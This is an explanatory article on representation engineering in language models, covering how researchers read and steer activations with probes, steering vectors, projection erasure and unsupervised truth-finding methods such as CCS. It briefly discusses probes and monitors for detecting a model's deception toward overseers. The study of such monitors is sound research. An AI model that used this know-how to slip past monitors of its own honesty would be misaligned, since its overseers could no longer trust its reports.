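# Representation engineering: reading and steering the internals of language models

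## What it means to read and change a model's internal representations

Representation engineering is a set of methods for finding how a neural network encodes a concept, such as honesty or sentiment, in its internal activity, and for using that knowledge to measure the concept or change what the network does. Researchers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take in text and calculate what text is likely to follow. To do this, a model computes many intermediate numbers, which anyone running it on their own hardware can record or overwrite as it runs. A researcher might record these numbers while the model processes honest and dishonest statements and find a consistent difference between the two sets. The researcher can then look for that difference when the model processes new text, or add it to the numbers to try to change the model's output.

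*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the field its name and divided the work into reading and control. Reading means locating a concept inside the network and measuring how strongly it is present. Control means changing the internal encoding to change the output.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257. The model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and starts its computation from these lists.

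A stack of layers then revises the lists. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and for the token at position i a head computes a weighted sum over that token and all earlier ones:

hᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁W + aᵢ₂x₂W + … + aᵢᵢxᵢW

Here x₁ to xᵢ are the current lists for the tokens, W is a matrix of learned numbers, and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to one. The head computes the weights from the lists, so a word like "it" can put most of its weight on the noun it refers to. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

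Neither block replaces the list it started from. Each adds its output to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for intervening on model internals, write one layer as two additions:

m = x + attention(x)

x′ = m + feedforward(m)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running total the residual stream. At any point it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and layers pass information to one another only through it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list at the last token into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

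An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Papers also call it a "hidden state" or "representation"; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representations" and "activations" interchangeably. The length of the list is the model's width. It is 768 in GPT-2-small, 2,880 in both models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and in the tens of thousands in the largest models, according to Elhage and colleagues. A list of 2,880 numbers fixes a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Distance, angle and projection work by the same arithmetic in both spaces.

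To find a concept such as honesty, researchers look for a direction in activation space rather than a single number. A direction is a vector, an arrow with a length and an orientation, that a researcher takes to stand for a concept. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and there is no reason to expect the 512th to mean anything by itself. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions, remains in dispute.

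The additive design also explains why an intervention at one layer can affect everything after it. Information written to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues found only hints that some components do this. A vector added at layer 10 of 28 is thus still available at layer 20. The two equations above leave out that the model rescales its copy of the activation to a standard size before each block. The effect of an added vector therefore depends on its size relative to the activation, so the same multiplier can have a strong effect in one model and a weak effect in another.

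### From a concept to an intervention

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and finds a common structure. A researcher identifies how the model represents a concept, expresses that representation as a mathematical object, and applies the object to new inputs.

To identify how a model represents a concept, researchers usually start with texts in which the concept is present and others in which it is absent or reversed. The best texts are contrastive pairs, which differ, as far as possible, only in the concept of interest. For honesty, researchers can ask the model the same question twice, instructing it to answer honestly one time and to lie the other. Carelessly chosen pairs lead to a direction that represents the wrong feature. If the inputs are multiple-choice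 questions and the honest answer is always option A, the direction may encode the letter A, so Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order of the options.

The researcher then runs the model on the texts and records activations, choosing a layer, a place within the layer and a token. The last token of the input is a common choice because attention only runs backwards, so only that token can draw on the entire text. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, asks seven models for the emotion in a passage and compares the models using their activations at the last input token. Other identification methods don't use labelled texts. Some search for a vector that produces a desired output, and some learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations.

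Methods most often represent a concept as a vector of the same length as an activation, though some use a matrix, or a matrix and a vector together. This choice involves an assumption about geometry. For example, a single vector cannot capture a concept that the model represents as a circle.

In the last step, the researcher can compute a score from the vector and leave the model alone, change the activations as the model runs, or change the weights (the learned numbers in the model's matrices) so that the model produces altered activations by itself. Researchers disagree about which of these options count as representation engineering. Wehner and colleagues include a method only if it manipulates representations to control behaviour, which makes reading a preliminary. Zou and colleagues gave reading and control equal standing, and *REVEAL* (2026), a paper on the internal states of AI agents,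 still describes the framework as a pair of the two. A monitor that only checks for deception therefore counts as representation engineering under the wider definition but not the narrower one.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each of a model's activations consists of only two numbers. Two honest statements produce (3,1) and (5,1), and two dishonest ones produce (1,1) and (1,3).

The simplest way to get a direction is the difference in means, the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones:

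v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The honest average is (4,1) and the dishonest average is (1,2), so v = (3,−1). When the examples come in pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. Here the differences are (3,1) − (1,1) = (2,0) and (5,1) − (1,3) = (4,−2), which average to (3,−1). Either pair alone would have given a different vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used single pairs, such as the prompts "Love" and "Hate", in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, but according to Wehner and colleagues, later studies got better vectors from larger sets.

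To read the concept in a new activation a, multiply it with v coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. This is the dot product:

score(a) = a · v

In the example the score is three times the first number minus the second. The honest statements score 8 and 14, the dishonest ones 2 and 0. A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages:

threshold = ½(μ⁺ + μ⁻) · v

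The halfway point, (2.5,1.5), has a score of 6. A new activation, (2,2), has a score of 6 − 2 = 4, which is below the threshold of 6, so the reading is "dishonest". The rule assigns each activation to the nearer average, and (2,2) is closer to (1,2) than to (4,1). A vector used this way is called a reading vector. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, often uses the same kind of weighted sum and threshold, but its weights are learned in training rather than computed by subtraction.

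A two-dimensional example makes separating labelled points look like stronger evidence than it is. In three or more dimensions, a flat boundary can always split four points in general position, however they are labelled. In 2,880 dimensions, the same is true of up to 2,881 points. A direction that separates the examples used to find it is therefore not evidence until it also separates new ones.

Control by vector addition uses the same v:

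a′ = a + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength, and v is now a steering vector. With α = 0.5, the activation (2,2) becomes (2,2) + (1.5,−0.5) = (3.5,1.5). Its score is 10.5 − 1.5 = 9, well within the honest range. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. In a real model, the altered activation goes on to the next layer. The researcher has to choose the layers and tokens at which to add the vector.

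Adding αv raises any score by α(v · v), which here is 0.5 × 10 = 5. For (2,2), α = 0.2 would have been enough to reach the threshold exactly. The same addition with α = 0.5 moves the statement at (5,1), which was already honest, to (6.5,0.5) and gives it a score of 19, higher than any in the examples. This can be a problem in practice. Wehner and colleagues cite work by Im and Li in which difference-in-means vectors greatly reduced performance on inputs that were already positive. Some newer methods therefore adjust the strength for each input.

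The other basic operation takes the direction out. Projection removal subtracts from the activation whatever part of it lies along v:

a′ = a − ((a · v) / (v · v)) v

For (2,2), the fraction is 4/10. Subtracting 0.4 × (3,−1) = (1.2,−0.4) leaves (0.8,2.4), whose score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Every activation scores zero after this step, so the score no longer separates honest from dishonest statements.

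In the example, however, the neutral score is the threshold, 6, and the most dishonest statement scored 0. A score of 0 isn't neutral because the formula measures from the origin, and the activations in the example are not centred there. To get a neutral result, a researcher has to move the activation to the midpoint instead, which for (2,2) means adding 0.2v to reach (2.6,1.8). This is easy to overlook when projection is described as "removing" a concept.

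Both kinds of change can also go into the weights. Adding a fixed vector to the output of a feed-forward block is the same as changing that block's bias, a constant that some models add anyway. For removal, one can edit the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they never write along v. With v scaled to length one, the edit is:

W′ = W − vvᵀW

### Neighbouring methods and competing names

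Turner and colleagues classify the ways of influencing a language model by where they intervene: on the weights, the choice of output tokens, the prompt, the token embeddings or the activations. Prompting changes the activations only indirectly, through the input text, and the person writing the prompt doesn't need to know how the model encodes anything. A prompt also takes up part of the limited text that a model can process at once, whereas a steering vector does not.

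Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired output, adjusting the weights to make such output more likely. This also changes the internal representations, without anyone having identified them. A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so one can switch it off or vary its strength from one request to the next. Wehner and colleagues place methods that train small additions to the weights on a spectrum between representation engineering and fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues trained such additions to produce a particular change in activations, while other methods train them to produce desired outputs.

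Researchers who analyze circuits instead want to reverse-engineer the computation itself by working out what information attention heads and neurons pass to one another. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, because even those were hard to reverse-engineer. A representation engineer, by contrast, can find and use an honesty direction without knowing how the model computes it. Zou and colleagues presented this "top-down" view as an alternative to circuits, but the two approaches overlap. Both rely on the residual stream, and Zhang and colleagues classify steering vectors as part of mechanistic interpretability, the field to which circuit analysis belongs.

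Turner and colleagues introduced the term "activation engineering" for changing activations at run time to control output. "Activation steering" means the same thing, and many authors use either term as a synonym for representation engineering. Wehner and colleagues prefer "representation engineering" as the broader name because one can also control representations through the weights, and Zou and colleagues use it to cover reading too. Activation steering is best understood as one part of representation engineering. "Activation addition" is narrower still and refers to the vector addition in the worked example.

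### Base, chat and small models

A base model has learned only to predict text, while a chat model has been trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Some experiments depend on this further training. Finding a direction for lying, for example, requires getting the model to lie on request, so Zou and colleagues used chat models for such behaviours.

Researchers measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the learned numbers in its matrices. They have no agreed limit for "small", but fewer than about 3 billion parameters is a workable one. GPT-2-small, a base model, has about 124 million parameters in 12 layers. Qwen3-0.6B, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 600 million in 28 layers. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) studies these two because they are small enough to make the analysis feasible, and argues that they differ from frontier models in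 width, depth and training data but not in structure. This is right for the residual stream but less true of the blocks, because the gpt-oss models replace the single feed-forward network in each layer with 32 or 128 alternatives, of which four are active for any token.

Researchers need access to a model's activations, whatever its size, which in practice limits outsiders to models whose weights anyone can download. Comparing such models by size is hard because they can differ in other ways. The seven chat models in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* range from about 1 to 9 billion parameters, but they come from three families with different designs and training. Larger models are not always deeper, either. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 36 layers, while the 7-billion one has 28. The paper therefore treats its size comparisons as descriptive, not as a controlled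 test of scale.

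## Probing classifiers and the dispute over what they show (2013–2022)

The idea that the difference between two vectors can stand for a concept is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied a recurrent network, an earlier type of language model that reads text one word at a time. In training, such a network learns one vector for each word in its vocabulary, much like a transformer's embeddings. Pairs of words in the same relation turned out to differ by roughly the same vector: "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars". Analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" then become arithmetic. With each letter standing for a word's vector, scaled to length one, the method computes

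y = b − a + c

and picks the word whose vector has the smallest angle to y. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen".

Mikolov and colleagues tested this on 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" Their longest vectors, 1,600 numbers combined from several networks, gave 39.6% correct answers, compared with 16.2% for vectors of 80 numbers. Guessing would get a small fraction of one per cent, so the regularity is real, but even the best vectors failed on most questions. They did much better on verbs (62.2%) than on adjectives (23.9%).

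### Linear probes

A word vector is the same in every sentence, whereas the activations inside a deep network depend on the whole input. To study activations, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer. For an activation h, the probe computes

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row for each class, so each class gets its own weighted sum of the numbers in h. The constants in b shift these sums, and softmax turns them into probabilities. With only two classes, this is logistic regression:

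p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This value is above one half exactly when w · h + b is above zero, which is the threshold rule from the worked example.

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the trained network and saves the activations. An optimiser then adjusts the probe's parameters, W and b, to raise the probability of the correct labels, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Because the problem is convex, the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The researcher then scores the probe on examples that were not used to train it.

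Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers, including ResNet-50, a network of about 25 million parameters that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its layers add to a running total, as a transformer's do. A probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell at almost every step, reaching 31% after the last of the network's 16 blocks. No layer can add information about the photograph that the input did not contain, so the later layers must be rearranging that information into a form that a flat boundary can separate. Probe accuracy thus measures how accessible information is, rather than whether it is present.

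The same paper contains an early warning that a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also put probes into a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it was trained. Passing the images through its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### A probe for syntax

Linguists describe the grammar of a sentence as a tree, which a classifier cannot predict as a single label. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, therefore looked for the tree in the distances between activations. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the words "chef" and "was" are one step apart in the tree, although five words separate them. "Store" stands right next to "was" but is four steps away in the tree. The structural probe is a matrix B that defines a new distance between words i and j:

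distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

B is trained so that these distances match the number of steps between words in trees drawn by human annotators. The tree for a new sentence is the set of links that connects all its words with the smallest total distance. A second matrix B, trained in the same way, gives each word's depth in the tree as ‖Bhᵢ‖².

Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for ELMo and BERT, but not for simple baselines. ELMo is a recurrent network with about 94 million parameters. BERT is a transformer from Google that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, the seventh layer encodes the most syntax, according to *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021). *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reviews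 later work in which a single probe recovered tree distances from a multilingual BERT in every language tested. Syntax is also an early example of a concept that needs a subspace rather than one direction, since B keeps many dimensions of the activation.

Hewitt's own account of the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, shows recovered trees from BERT-large (about 340 million parameters) that attach "the" to a verb, an error no parser would make. The trees still kept subjects close to their verbs, even when several other nouns came between them in the sentence. Hewitt also concedes that probing addresses only a proxy question, which is whether the model encodes a property in a form that the particular probe can extract.

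### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe has its own learned weights, and with enough labelled examples it might learn grammar from the labels instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 tags such as "plural noun". For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave it to all occurrences of that word. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, and the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

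selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer and can therefore draw curved boundaries. On the first layer of ELMo, the results in per cent were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
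| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes score about equally well on the real tags. The large one can also memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The result was more extreme when probes had to predict which word each word depends on in the syntax tree. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random one. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

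Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe predict the tag. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of only 20.6.

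Other researchers agreed that probes need a baseline but disputed the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task looks nothing like language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best possible model for the control simply memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This score reflects the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through a prompt got 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The problem is the assumption that activations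 hold no information about the random labels. Each label depends on the word's identity, which activations do encode.

Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its probes might only detect how far along a chain of reasoning an activation comes from, so one of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position.

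### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is available. Researchers can test whether the model uses that information by erasing it and observing how the model's behavior changes. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an erasure method called iterative null-space projection. The method trains a linear probe for a property, then removes the direction of the probe's weight vector from every activation, using the projection removal shown in the worked example. The original probe can then no longer detect the property, but a new probe trained on the altered activations can often still detect it along another direction. The method therefore repeats both steps until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

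Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on gender in GloVe word vectors, which, like the 2013 vectors, are fixed for each word. They had labelled the words by their position along the line from "she" to "he", so a linear classifier could at first separate male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, about chance, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The method prevents linear classifiers from detecting a property, but a model made of non-linear layers may still be able to detect it.

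It may also remove more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the class means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection and changed other relations between words less. However, the 35 rounds scored better on one test of biased word associations.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the eraser on BERT-base. They removed a grammatical property from the final activations, which are 768 numbers long, and measured how well the model could still predict words. Since any damage to the activations might hurt, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. Before either change, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. (These words were visible in the input, which is why the figure is so high.)

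| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words correct after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
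| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing part of speech harms BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions does, so part of speech matters to the model. We can learn little from the dependency row, because removing 738 of 768 directions ruins the model's predictions whichever ones they are. A probe finds phrase boundaries easily, yet BERT predicts words just as well after they are erased.

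Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not track importance, and report a rank correlation of under 0.1 across the six properties. That figure depends on using raw accuracy, which is high for named entities mainly because 86% of words share one label. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats the most common label gives a correlation of about 0.77 with the loss in word prediction. Six data points cannot settle the matter, and the conclusion rests mostly on the result for phrase boundaries. However, when the experimenters hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, somewhat more than random removal did. BERT may also use the boundaries in an earlier layer and carry them to the last one without using them there, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

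### Finding truth without labels

Probing for truth is also difficult because people have to supply the labels. They can label only what they know, and a probe trained on their answers may learn what people believe instead of what the model represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They also used larger models, including GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and T5, with 11 billion, whereas ELMo and BERT have well under a billion.

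Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It starts by turning each question into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recording the activation for each version at its last token. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one set ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts from each activation the average of its own set:

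h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

A probe with a sigmoid then maps each of the two activations to a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, but a probe that always outputs 0.5 also minimizes it. The confidence term penalizes such a probe by pushing the smaller probability towards zero, though a probe that outputs zero for both would minimize this term. A pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while the pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25. For a new question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5.

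The loss stays the same if true and false are swapped, so the probe can separate the answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups and kept the better one. They describe a way to tell which group is true without labeled data, using statements joined by "and", but did not use it for their scores.

They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering sentiment, news and encyclopaedia topics, logical entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. Most datasets contributed 1,000 examples, 60% of them for training. They compared CCS with the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label. Excluding T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the models' answers 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of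 CCS also varied about half as much across phrasings of the question as that of the models' answers.

More than half of the four-point gain came from T5, which improved from 58.8% to 71.5%, while another model, RoBERTa, got slightly worse. Another experiment put a list of absurdly wrong answers before each question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when judged by its own answers, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have kept knowledge that its answers no longer reflected. But most of the other models were barely affected, and a list of correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the odd format may have confused it more than the falsehoods did.

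### Whether the loss singles out knowledge

CCS assumes that few features of a model other than truth are consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from other such features. If f is 1 when a question has some feature, such as an even number of words, and 0 when it does not, then a probe that outputs p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f has a perfect loss, even though it detects only that feature. The consistency term is (f − f)² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A second theorem shows that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, one can turn any probe into one for an arbitrary feature without changing its loss.

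The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS then did no better than chance at judging whether the reviews were positive, and many of its 50 training runs instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a less artificial version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

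The effect was weaker when Alice's view was only implied. In one test, she disliked capitalism and so always gave wrong answers about companies, but she answered correctly on other topics. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers about companies, while two standard clustering methods mostly matched the correct answers.

One of those methods, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which data vary most and makes no use of negation. Applied to the differences within contrast pairs, it averaged 70.1% accuracy in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies would predict. The accuracy thus seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs, and little from the loss that gave CCS its name. These methods tend to find whatever varies most within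 the pairs once the "Yes" and "No" averages are removed, which on simple datasets is often the correct answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) therefore tries to normalise away other prominent features before the search begins.

Burns suggested in 2022 that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many people and groups believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. Ordinary logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations did contain the information. But using labels brings back the problem that CCS was meant to avoid, which is especially serious when a probe is meant to detect deception by a model that knows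 more than its overseers.

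## The first steering vectors (2022 to August 2023)

Erasing a property shows whether a model depends on it, but gives researchers little control over what the model does instead. In 2022, researchers began adding vectors to a language model's activations to steer its output. The idea had a precedent in image generators. According to Turner and colleagues, researchers had by 2016 found a dimension that controlled whether a generated face smiled.

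### One vector for each sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether GPT-2-small could produce any given sentence if they added the right vector to its activations. They kept the model frozen, meaning that its weights never changed, and started from a random vector z of 768 numbers. Gradient descent then adjusted z in small steps, each one making the target sentence x more probable:

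ẑ = the z that maximises Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

The sum runs over the tokens of the sentence. To test the finished vector ẑ, they gave the model only a start-of-text marker, added ẑ, and took the most probable token at each step. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share and reaches 100 when the texts are identical.

Vectors added in the middle of the network worked almost perfectly. At the sixth of the 12 layers, adding the vector at every token gave a score of 100, and adding it only at the first token gave 99.8. The score fell to 34.0 at the embeddings and to 6.7 just before the final matrix. The search was also reliable. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight random starting points led to a vector that reproduced the sentence exactly.

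A vector of this size could simply store the sentence, since its 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes at two bytes each and a 128-word sentence needs only about 900 bytes as plain text. Subramani and colleagues therefore repeated the search with shuffled sentences and strings of random tokens. Both were harder to recover than real sentences, so the vectors must rely partly on what GPT-2 has learned about English.

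The vectors did not generalise because each search optimised for a single sentence, and a new sentence needed a new search. Of 24 vectors drawn at random from the same region of the space, only five produced full sentences, and the rest produced single tokens or phrases.

Averages of these vectors were more useful. Subramani and colleagues computed the difference in means between 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, using the optimised vectors instead of the model's own activations. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made the model write "tasty" instead of "bland", while adding the unscaled difference changed nothing. Steering from positive to negative sometimes produced repetitive text. The method did about as well as an older system trained for the task, but every test sentence first needed its own optimised vector. This is evidence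 that sentiment has a consistent direction among the optimised vectors, but it doesn't show that the direction would steer a model that is writing freely.

### The Othello board inside a language model

A board game allows a more exact test, because the rules determine what a model should do after each change to its activations. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model had eight layers and a width of 512, or roughly 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its training data did not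 include the rules or a picture of the board.

Training reduced the share of the model's top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. The model had not just memorised games, because Li and colleagues got a similar result when they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new model without any games that began with it. The new model made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

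They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. On the untrained network, these probes were still wrong about a quarter of the time, which suggests that they weren't simply computing the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a non-linear form.

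To find out whether the model uses this representation, they chose a square, decided what it should contain, and changed the activation until the probe agreed:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss when the altered board is treated as the correct answer. This is gradient descent again, but it adjusts the activation x and keeps the probe fixed. They did this at the last token in five successive layers, because later layers can otherwise use information from before the change. In one example, a disc flipped at one layer returned to its old colour at the next.

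They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most probable moves and counted both the wrong and the missing ones. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards that cannot arise in legal play, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The training data contained no games that led to such boards, so these results are good evidence that the model computes its moves from an internal representation of the board.

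*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the conclusion about non-linearity. It probed the same model but labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes reached up to 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% for linear probes on black and white, and 98.7% for the earlier probes with a hidden layer.

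The difference arises because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and converting "mine" and "yours" to black and white requires a product. Black normally moves on odd turns and white on even ones. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and an odd turn is +1 and an even turn is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of the two numbers gives that product. The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the model's task better, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

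Nanda and colleagues could then replace the gradient search with vector addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. When they emptied a square, the average was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. Both methods worked only when applied at enough layers.

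A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that a model lacks a direction for something, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto models. They also admit that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which quantity an observer considers natural.

The encoded board doesn't explain everything the model does. From the middle of the game on, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because a simpler rule works when few squares are empty. Changing the encoded board still changed the model's moves in this phase, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer version encodes the board linearly but doesn't use it to choose moves, while a version with four layers and one attention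 head behaves much like the original.

### Steering a maze-solving network

Turner and colleagues had tried adding vectors to a maze-solving network before they turned to language models, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes this work. The network has 3.5 million parameters, sees the maze as an image, and learned from rewards to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

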